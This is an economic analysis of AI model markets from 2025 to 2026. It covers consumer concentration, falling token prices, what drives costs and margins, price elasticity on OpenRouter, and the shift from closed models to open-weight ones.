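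A company that already owns a phone system, search engine or messaging app can put its assistant where people will see it without looking for it. Many will find it good enough and never install another. Similarweb's search data offer some support for this, since Google's automatic AI summaries kept spreading while AI Mode, which people have to choose, grew fast and then levelled off. Google is now merging both with ordinary Search into one product, according to *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026). That would put the chatbot in front of people who never chose it.

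It is less clear that placement explains Gemini's rise. Similarweb credits Google's distribution through Search, Android and its office software, but this is a correlation, and Gemini improved over the same period. 9to5Google reports that Google said its image-editing model, Nano Banana, brought in 23 million new Gemini users. On American phones, Gemini also grew more slowly than the other challengers, even though Google makes Android.

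**Memory and chat history.** Suppose someone has spent a year telling an assistant about their allergies, their job and their children's schools. A new assistant knows none of this, so its first answers will be worse even if its model is better. The longer the person stays, the more they lose by leaving. So far this is mostly reasoning rather than evidence. Long-term memory was the second most requested feature in Awan and colleagues' survey, in 19 of 159 answers, which shows that people want it but not that it keeps them from leaving. A better test would compare how often people leave with memory turned on and off. If users can export their history to a rival, they have less to lose by switching.

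Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. Companies with advertising or another profitable business can cover the cost of free users for longer than a new developer with neither, which must charge from the start or spend investors' money. Similarweb estimates that 26% of ChatGPT's answers contain an ad. Alphabet, which can fund its chatbot from its other businesses, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

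Free products limit what rivals can charge. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. In response, 43.5% said they would stay on the same plan, 21.7% would choose a cheaper plan, 20.3% would move to a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI assistants. But none of this evidence shows that free tiers have driven a developer out of the market. In late 2025 they were helping a smaller developer, DeepSeek, since 93% of its users in the survey paid nothing.

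Usage data is the weakest case of the five. The argument is that a developer with more users can learn from their conversations where its model fails, train on those conversations, and attract still more users with the improved model. ChatGPT has had the most users throughout, yet respondents rated Claude at 3.80, ChatGPT at 3.78 and DeepSeek at 3.78. Five-point ratings could hide a real difference in quality, but a data advantage large enough for one developer to capture the market should have been easier to see.

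### Consumers compared with businesses

On the closest available measures, the consumer market is more concentrated than the business market, but the gap is closing. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index can be calculated from shares of visits because each visit goes to only one site. The business figures below come from the Menlo Ventures surveys.

| | Consumer web visits | Business use of model APIs |
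|---|---|---|
| **Mid-2025** | 5,900–6,000 | 2,131–2,300 |
| **End of 2025** | about 5,000 | 2,770–2,914 |
| **May 2026** | 3,600–3,750 | – |

The gap between the consumer and business indexes shrank from about 3,700 points in November to a little over 2,100 in May. The consumer index fell as Gemini grew, and the business index rose as Anthropic did, though part of that rise may come from Menlo's change of method. The gap would have narrowed less if the business index had stayed at its November level. In May, the consumer market was still as concentrated as one split equally among only 2.7 firms.

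The comparison between the consumer and business markets depends on which businesses and consumer products count. The Andreessen Horowitz survey of very large companies implies an index between 3,136 and 5,072, so the market among those buyers may be at least as concentrated as the consumer market. Apptopia's app shares for January 2026 give a consumer index of roughly 2,900 to 3,100, close to Menlo's business figure. Visit counts weight free users and subscribers equally, so consumer revenue could be more concentrated than consumer traffic.

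Counting AI inside search could reverse the trend. Of every 100 chatbot visits in May 2026, ChatGPT had 53, Google 27 and Claude 9. If people also used Google's AI search features 100 times for every 100 chatbot visits, Google would have 127 of 200 uses, or 63.5%, and ChatGPT would have 26.5%. The index would be about 4,750, well above the figure for chatbot sites alone.

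## How fast prices fall, and which prices do not

The price of AI can be measured in four ways. The quality-adjusted price is the lowest price anyone charges for a fixed level of capability. The list price is what a developer advertises for its newest frontier model. The average price paid per token depends on each model's price and on which models customers choose. The cost of a finished task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. Since 2023, the quality-adjusted price has fallen far faster than the other three.

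### The price of a fixed level of capability

To adjust prices for quality, Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They then tracked the lowest input price in each group. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. The price of matching o1, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long reasoning steps before it answers), fell at least as fast.

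*LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a comparison from the 2026 version of the study. After telecoms deregulation in the 1990s, long-distance call prices took 15 years to fall about 90%, while computing became roughly a hundred times cheaper per decade under Moore's law.

Some buyers gain less than that. The cheapest model that matches GPT-4's score may be slower, less reliable, or worse at tasks the eight tests don't cover.

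Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price per token of models that match GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six tests and a range of scores, its estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The fastest falls came in the last year of that period, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

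In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score fell much more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on the whole test by the lowest price then available, which accounts for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. They excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. Their data start in April 2024, after some of the steepest early price falls.

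The rate of decline depended heavily on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the researchers had 21 data points, too few to establish that the cost fell.

| | Period | What the price buys | Fall per year |
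|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | A million tokens from a model that matches GPT-4 on science questions | 40-fold |
| Demirer and colleagues | Two years, to late 2025 | A million input tokens from a GPT-4-class model | about 32-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to October 2025 | A whole test completed at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |

For a business paying for completed work, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is probably the best guide of the three, because it includes the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from early 2026, also puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, with caveats. All of these estimates predate the price cuts of summer 2026.

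### List prices

Closed models' prices rarely changed after launch in the period that Demirer and colleagues studied. Weighted by usage, they changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. At those rates, a closed model's price changes about once every two years, while an open-weight model's price at any one host changes about every ten weeks. Few models stay popular for two years, so most closed models kept their launch price for as long as many customers used them.

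Closed developers also lowered the quality-adjusted price by releasing better models at the old price. Anthropic, for instance, charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began cutting the prices of models already on sale. On 30 July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It had announced Luna five weeks earlier. In August it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, by more than 20% (Business Standard, *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%*, 2026). On 22 September it released new versions of Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less (rates in Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). Anthropic launched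 a cheaper Claude Opus the same day.

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices below, in dollars per million tokens. The third price in each cell is for "cache reads". An agent working through a long task resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and the model's developer charges this much lower price for the part that the model has already processed.

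| | Earlier version: input / output / cache read | Later version: input / output / cache read |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable** | Fable 5 (June): 10 / 50 / 1 | Fable 5.1 (September): 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| **Claude Opus** | Opus 5 (July): 5 / 25 / 0.50 | Opus 5.5 (September): 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| **GPT Sol** | GPT-5.6 (June): 5 / 30 / 0.50 | GPT-6.1 (September): 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| **GPT Luna** | GPT-5.6 (June): 1 / 6 / 0.10 | GPT-6 (September): 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |

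Sol's input price fell 60% in about three months, and Luna's fell 90%. In late October OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra at half Sol's new price, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026).

The input and output prices of the most capable models did not fall. Anthropic kept Fable at $10 and $50. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra, which replaced Sol as its flagship in September, so its best model then cost twice as much per input token as in June. Google planned to raise Gemini 4 Argon's introductory prices to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

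*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds a similar split over a longer period. It estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices follow no steady trend. The fits are weak, since time explains only 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-range prices and 3% in flagship prices. The tiers are also defined by price, with flagships costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that drops below $5 leaves the flagship group and its price cut isn't fully counted. The paper also applies these tiers inconsistently, because its main example of mid-range decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is a flagship price.

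### What customers pay per token

On OpenRouter, the average price paid per million input tokens stayed close to $1 throughout 2025, while the average for output tokens moved between about $2 and $4. For these averages, Demirer and colleagues weighted each model's price by its tokens. They could not see cache reads, so the averages overstate what customers who used them paid.

The average stayed level because customers moved to better models. Suppose a firm pays $1 per million tokens for a leading model, and a year later another model does the same work for 10 cents. If the firm instead pays $1 for the newest model, its average price hasn't changed, even though the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 90%. The usage data fit this explanation. In January 2025, half of all tokens on OpenRouter went through models scoring at least 0.30 on the Intelligence Index, where GPT-4 scores 0.24. By the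 end of the year, the median had risen to 0.44.

Most customers still didn't buy the best model. In December 2025, 90% of tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7.

In 2026 the average finally fell. The effective price among Ramp's business customers peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March and fell 41% to $0.68 by September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). In his November report, Kharazian found that the average had fallen another 21% over the previous month, which would bring it to about $0.54 if it started from $0.68. Prices fell similarly for customers of Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many developers' models. Woolf reports that by October their cost per token was 43.3% of the April level.

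Lower list prices explain part of the fall in the average price, and some firms have moved work to cheaper models. Businesses have told Ramp that they now limit staff use of frontier models by default. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. But that was above their share at the start of July, so a move to cheaper models can't explain a fall in the average price over the whole summer. In October frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending.

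Growing use of agents can also lower the average price per token, even when no developer changes a price. Agents send huge numbers of cheap cache reads, which lower the average if they are counted.

### What a finished task costs

The bill for a coding task can be far from the advertised price. Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens from cache and uses 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

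| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache reads** | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| **New input** | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| **Output** | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| **Total** | $8.50 | $4.80 |

Input and output prices are only 20% lower for Opus 5.5, but the task costs 44% less because the price of cache reads fell by 60%. Anthropic estimates a saving of 40% on typical use, according to EconoTimes.

Woolf writes that cache reads make up 96–99% of spending on coding agents. If so, Anthropic's three-quarters cut to Fable's cache price would have reduced the cost of using Fable by 70–75%. That share of spending looks too high. In the example, cache reads are 97% of the tokens but only 59% of the Opus 5 bill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) says that halving the cache price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves about 20% on most agent work, which implies that cache reads were about 40% of the bill.

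The saving on a task can also be smaller than the price cut. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* that Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. But Anthropic estimates that it is only about 75% cheaper to run. This may be because longer prompts get a smaller discount, or because the new model uses more tokens for the same work. If extra tokens explained the whole difference, Haiku 5.5 would be using 2.5 times as many as Haiku 4.5.

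Until late 2025, this effect cancelled out the fall in prices on some tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model through GPQA-Diamond had risen, while the average cost for SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly flat. Newer models scored better, but they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Running some of them on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

### Why prices fall

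Better chips process more tokens for each dollar of hardware and electricity. Better software gets more out of the same chips, for example by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. Developers have also learned to get the same ability from less computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold. Rivals can also force a developer to accept less profit on each token.

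Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, reasoning that competition between hosts keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. They divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs. For example, if reaching a given score becomes four times cheaper in a year while computing becomes a quarter cheaper (a factor of 1.33), software and model design account for the remaining threefold improvement (4 / 1.33). They estimated that the actual improvement from software and model design was also about threefold a year.

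That estimate is too high if hosts' profit margins were shrinking over the same period. The number of hosts on OpenRouter more than tripled in the year to December 2025. Demirer and colleagues found surprisingly large price differences between hosts of the same model, so not all of those hosts can have been selling close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues reduced this problem by using the cheapest host's price each time.

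They also found that prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, a sign of competition. Among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA-Diamond, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones. Better hardware alone would not produce this difference.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes 103.7% of the fall in costs to software and model design, and slightly less than zero to chips. The paper counts whatever its measured inputs can't explain as technical progress. Since its data are prices rather than developers' actual costs, a shrinking profit margin would look like better software. The paper also finds that the price trend changed in May 2024 and concludes that competition replaced technology as the main cause. The statistical test can show when the trend changed, but not why. That month, DeepSeek started selling a cheap model and OpenAI released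 GPT-4o, which was much cheaper than GPT-4.

Competition has grown. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price point rose from two to eight in three years, according to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026).

### Falling costs or falling margins

A price cut is evidence of commoditization only if the price falls faster than the cost of running the model. Suppose a model sells for $1 per million tokens and costs 50 cents to run, and the developer cuts the price to 20 cents. The developer still keeps half the price as margin if the running cost has fallen to 10 cents, but only a tenth if it has fallen to 18 cents.

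OpenAI attributed its July cuts to lower costs. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits improvements in the models and in the software that runs them, and OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 had helped reduce its own running costs. Anthropic likewise said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5. Moyo's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (2026) reported both the efficiency gains and growing price competition.

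Lower costs probably don't explain all of Luna's price cut. To keep the same percentage margin, its running cost would have had to fall to a fifth of what it was within five weeks of its announcement. Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. He also sees OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other. A week after Anthropic priced Opus 5.5's cache reads at 5% of its input price, OpenAI adopted the same ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol.

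Developers' margins would best show whether a price cut comes from lower costs or from developers accepting less profit, but margins depend on running costs that few outsiders can see. Without that data, comparing prices across the market can help. A cheaper chip that everyone can buy should lower prices at many companies, including those that host open-weight models. A cut by one developer just after a rival's launch looks more like a loss of margin, although a private software improvement could produce the same pattern. Whether a temporary discount lasts is also evidence, because a developer whose costs have fallen can afford to keep the lower price. OpenAI said its August price cut for Sol would last three months, but then replaced the model with a cheaper one.

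A developer may also accept thin margins to win customers. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) interview with the economist Alex Smolin, describes a model in which the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing one more. A developer maximizing profit would instead use subscriptions or volume discounts to charge customers different amounts. Smolin takes the flat API rates at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a sign that they are prioritizing growth over short-term profit. Flat rates are weak evidence about margins, since they can be well above cost and large customers often negotiate private discounts.

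Smolin's model also predicts that when a cheap open-weight rival arrives, a closed developer will lose the customers who place little value on quality and keep those who value it most. It implies that the developer should cut prices for the customers in between. Pricing in 2026 partly fits this, since input and output prices for the top models did not change. But OpenAI made its deepest cuts at the bottom of its range, where his model predicts customers will leave anyway.

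### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. If it is stronger than −1, a price cut brings in more revenue, because the extra sales outweigh the lower price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, using 32,539 daily observations and this equation:

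log Q = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(throughput) + β₃ log(latency) + β₄ log(context) + γ + δ + ε

*Q* is the number of tokens that one host processes for one model in one day. Throughput is how quickly the host generates text, latency is the wait before the first token, and context is the longest prompt the host accepts. The coefficient β₁ is the price elasticity, and ε is the variation not explained by the other terms.

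The other two terms, γ and δ, are fixed effects, which remove differences that could be mistaken for the effect of price. Each model has a separate γ for each day, which removes surges of interest in the model, since these affect all of its hosts. Each pairing of a host and a model has its own δ, which removes lasting advantages such as a host's good reputation. This leaves the change in a host's sales when its price moves relative to other hosts' prices for the same model.

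With a fixed effect only for the date, the estimated elasticity is −0.55. This estimate mixes the effects of price and quality, because better models both cost more and attract more use. Adding a fixed effect for each model changes the estimate to −1.08, and the full set of controls gives −1.11.

With a price elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens (0.9^−1.11 = 1.124) and earns about 1% more revenue (0.9 × 1.124 = 1.012). The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −1.54. Across that interval, the effect of the same cut on revenue could range from a 3% fall to a 6% rise.

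An elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly weak for companies selling the same model. If customers cared only about price and noticed every change, they would all move to the cheapest host. At this elasticity, a profit-maximizing host would charge about ten times its running cost, by the standard formula (1.11 / 0.11). Few could do that with ten or more rivals selling the same weights. Many customers probably take longer than a day to react, so daily data miss part of the response. Hosts may also cut prices when business is slow, which would make price cuts look less effective than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out these biases.

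The estimate doesn't measure demand for AI as a whole, because when one host cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other hosts of the same model. If every host cut its price by 10%, total use of the model would grow only as much as customers found new work for it or switched from other models. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers' decisions, since the software can choose a host automatically, based partly on price. The data cover only open-weight models, because closed ones cost nearly the same wherever they are sold.

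Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the short-run elasticity for the whole market to be weaker than −1. That would be evidence against the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases total spending on it. Over several years, demand could respond much more strongly as companies find new uses for cheaper models and build products around them.

In October 2026, Kharazian found that spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic while the average price fell 21%. If the price fell equally at both, their customers used roughly 27–29% more tokens than the month before, which would suggest an elasticity slightly stronger than −1 if the lower price caused the whole increase. But customers would have bought some of those extra tokens at the old price, because use was already growing and both developers had just released better models.

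## Whether open-weight models replace closed ones

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that customers sent through Vercel's gateway but received only 14% of the estimated spending, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. It's unclear how much of that work would otherwise have gone to closed models, because cheap tokens attract work that nobody would have paid closed-model prices for.

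### How publishing the weights lowers the price

The developer of a closed model decides who sells it and usually what they charge. In 2025, for example, every seller of Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over the price, because other companies can host the model too. These hosts have no training bill to recover, so they can make money at any price above their running costs. If the developer charges much more than they do, its customers can buy the same model from them. In autumn 2025, sixteen hosts sold DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5.

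Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same Intelligence Index score (95% confidence interval: about 67% to 94%). Their regression uses the input prices of 152 models and also controls for each model's age, context length and developer. Because of the developer control, the estimate relies heavily on the few companies that sell both kinds of model, such as OpenAI and Google, but the result is almost the same (89%) without it.

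Competition among hosts probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models with more hosts tend to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and log price is only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. Hosts may also prefer models that are cheap to run, so some of the 87% may reflect lower running costs rather than thinner margins.

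The discount is also smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one on a later version of the same index and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed, and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the scores come from Artificial Analysis and the prices from the vendors. A customer who needs nearly the best model available can save 40% by choosing an open-weight one, and a customer who can use an older or smaller model may save far more.

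### Hosts of the same model sell different services

Two hosts with identical weights can offer quite different products. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 14% of hosts generated text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Also, 14% of hosts, possibly including some of the same ones, took more than five times as long as the quickest host to produce the first token. Only about 44% of hosts offered the shortest context length available for their model.

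*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports similar differences in late 2025, measured through AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among hosts. The share of requests that got a slow response ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others. Some hosts reported failed requests as successes and returned an empty reply, so a customer's software couldn't detect the failure. Hosts can also store a model's parameters less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but may make its answers worse. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that choosing a host is difficult.

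The two studies disagree about prices. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for the same open-weight model varied widely among hosts, with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 times the average price. Li and colleagues found that most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the developer's own price. The samples differ, since about 89% of AI Ping's requests came from China and its price comparison covers only popular models. But AI Ping's routing test suggests that not all prices were that close to the developer's. Sending about 1.5 million requests for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to selected hosts cost 4,577 yuan, 38% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price.

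Speed explains part of the difference in price between hosts. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged more, but found no clear link between price and the other measures of quality. In AI Ping's data, 77% of default routing settings put performance ahead of cost, which suggests that many customers are willing to pay for it. Hosts that compete on speed can keep some margin even when they all sell the same weights.

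### Closed models kept most of the market in 2025

Nagle and Yue found that from May to September 2025, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue. Weighted by use, closed models averaged $1.86 per million input tokens and open-weight models averaged $0.23. The price gap is also 87% here, but it compares the models customers bought rather than models with equal scores. On the science test GPQA, the open-weight models that customers used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

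Customers used GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, even though Qwen3 was cheaper and scored higher on two tests. Qwen3 cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. It scored 0.75 to GPT-4.1's 0.67 on GPQA, and 0.52 to 0.46 on a coding test.

To estimate how much this cost customers, Nagle and Yue looked at each closed model in each week of summer 2025 and checked whether some open-weight model both scored higher and cost less. Where one did, they recalculated the bill as if every customer had switched to it. They repeated this with four tests and three rules for choosing the replacement. The recalculated total spending was 57% to 80% lower, with a median reduction of 71%. They then extrapolated from a Menlo Ventures survey to estimate a $35.1 billion market for 2025, which put the forgone saving at about $25 billion a year.

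The $25 billion is much less certain than the market shares. OpenRouter had about 0.5% of the spending in that estimate, so Nagle and Yue multiply the result for OpenRouter by roughly 190 and assume that its customers resemble everyone else. They also assume that a model with a higher score on one test would do every customer's work at least as well, using about the same number of tokens. They acknowledge that customers could have made some of the savings by moving to a newer closed model.

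They interpret the figure as a measure of how much customers value everything prices and test scores leave out, including reliability and avoiding the trouble of switching. But some customers may not have known about the cheaper models, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Estimates of open-weight models' share of the 2025 market differ. In their results, Demirer and colleagues report that the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as Grok Code Fast 1 and other closed models from xAI became popular. In their introduction, they say the share was below 30% throughout, but the 45% is the better figure because it comes from the weekly data that the introduction summarises. Nagle and Yue found a share of only 15% to 30% on OpenRouter between May and September. They set out to measure paid use, so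 free requests to open-weight models may explain some of the difference.

### The shift to open-weight models in 2026

The closed models of the four leading US developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens in the first half of 2026. Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives these weekly estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*:

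| Week beginning | All tokens | The four developers' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 January 2025** | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| **19 January 2026** | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| **20 July 2026** | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Between January and July 2026, the four developers' volume nearly tripled while everyone else's grew about fifteenfold, so closed models lost share even though their use grew.

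The other 77% includes closed models from other developers, so it isn't all open-weight. In January 2025 the four had 64% of tokens and open-weight models had about 25%, which leaves roughly 11% for other closed models. If other closed models had a similar share in July 2026, open-weight models would have had about two-thirds. That fits Akimitsu's finding that Chinese open-weight models alone had about two-thirds of activity on 20 July.

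The open-weight share has probably grown since then. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share on Vercel's gateway had passed 70% for the first time. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were the only closed models from the four US developers among the ten most used, and together they had 12% of the top ten's tokens. The other eight models came from Nvidia and Chinese developers, which usually publish their weights.

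These figures can change a lot from week to week. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the most used model, processed 77.8 trillion tokens that week, down 28% from the week before, and use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65%.

OpenRouter's traffic became more concentrated again as open-weight use grew. In the week to 22 November, two DeepSeek models processed 80 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That 38% share alone adds about 1,470 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, more than Akimitsu's total of 1,149 for July. But DeepSeek has less power over prices than a closed-model developer with the same share would have, because other hosts can sell any model whose weights DeepSeek publishes.

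Neither marketplace shows total open-weight use, because the data exclude models that companies run on their own hardware. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every available measure of open-model adoption very imprecise. He reports that Fireworks, one host, announced in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customised by its customers. OpenRouter's total for all models that month was about 30 trillion a day. But the marketplace data also exclude large amounts of closed-model use.

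### Why closed models still earn most of the money

Because closed models cost so much more per token, their share of revenue falls much more slowly than their share of tokens. If *c* is the closed share of tokens, and average prices are the ones that Nagle and Yue found:

closed share of revenue = 1.86*c* / (1.86*c* + 0.23(1 − *c*))

When closed models have 80% of tokens, they earn 97% of the revenue. At 23% of tokens they would still earn about 71%, and open-weight models would earn as much as closed ones only if the closed share fell to 11%. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of 2026 revenue. The calculation uses 2025 prices, applies input prices to every token, and counts everything outside the four US developers' closed models as open-weight.

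Closed models had 44% of Vercel's tokens in August. At that share, the formula predicts they would receive 86% of spending, which matches Vercel's estimate. The average token from a closed model on Vercel cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model, compared with 8.1 times in Nagle and Yue's data a year earlier. So closed models kept a large price premium even as they lost share.

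Total spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while paid token use rose 44-fold and the average price per token fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Part of that price fall must come from customers moving towards cheaper models, since the list prices of the best closed models barely changed. But in the latest four-week comparison, spending hardly changed even though paid tokens rose 39%. If that continues, closed developers could start to lose revenue on OpenRouter as well as share.

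### Whether firms switch or add

Most firms that try open-weight models still pay for closed ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's data paid for a model-serving platform, which gives access to many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. That was up from 4.5% in January. Of the firms paying for a platform in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. So only about 0.2% of all AI-buying firms (3.6% of 5.8%) paid for a platform but not for OpenAI or Anthropic.

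These firms' median spending on AI was $248 per employee in June, up 21% from May and about 23 times the median for all AI-buying firms. Ramp suggests that they use cheaper models to do more with AI rather than to spend less on it.

Ramp calls this measure an imperfect proxy, and it can miss a large shift. It leaves out open-weight models that a firm runs itself or buys through its usual cloud provider. It also counts firms rather than tokens, so a company that moves nearly all its work to DeepSeek but keeps a few Claude subscriptions still counts as an Anthropic customer. This matters most for heavy users, because a few of them supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp customers, and the two companies could lose much of that revenue if those few switched.

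At least one such firm, the startup Lindy, has moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to a July 2026 CNBC article that Taboga cites. Taboga also cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading US model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

Partial switching is probably more common. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, also from July, describes companies that use cheaper models for summaries, data extraction and routine coding, and expensive ones for their hardest problems. An investor quoted there predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. In the illustration above, closed models with 5% of tokens would get about 30% of the revenue. Their share could be larger if the hardest requests use the most tokens or are priced higher.

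### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases show that open-weight models can compete with closed ones at very different prices. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released on 20 January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science at about a twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, though later analyses questioned them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, but its price was much closer to those of its American rivals than R1's had been.

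Taboga compared how share prices moved around the two releases:

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price per million tokens (input / output)** | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| **A leading closed rival** | o1-preview: $15 / $60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 / $30 |
| **Dates of price changes** | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| **S&P 500** | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| **Nasdaq 100** | −3.0% | −3.1% |
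| **Nvidia** | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| **Alphabet** | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| **Zhipu AI** | – | −35.1% |
| **MiniMax** | – | −17.1% |

K3's price advantage was smaller than its list prices suggest, because it used many more tokens than most models. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model with a somewhat lower score. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

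Taboga argues that investors drew different lessons from the releases of R1 and K3. R1 suggested that companies could train and run good models with far fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia. K3 was another strong model at a price that others already charged, so it mainly threatened developers that sell little besides models. Zhipu AI, which had the best open-weight model before K3, lost over a third of its market value. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%.

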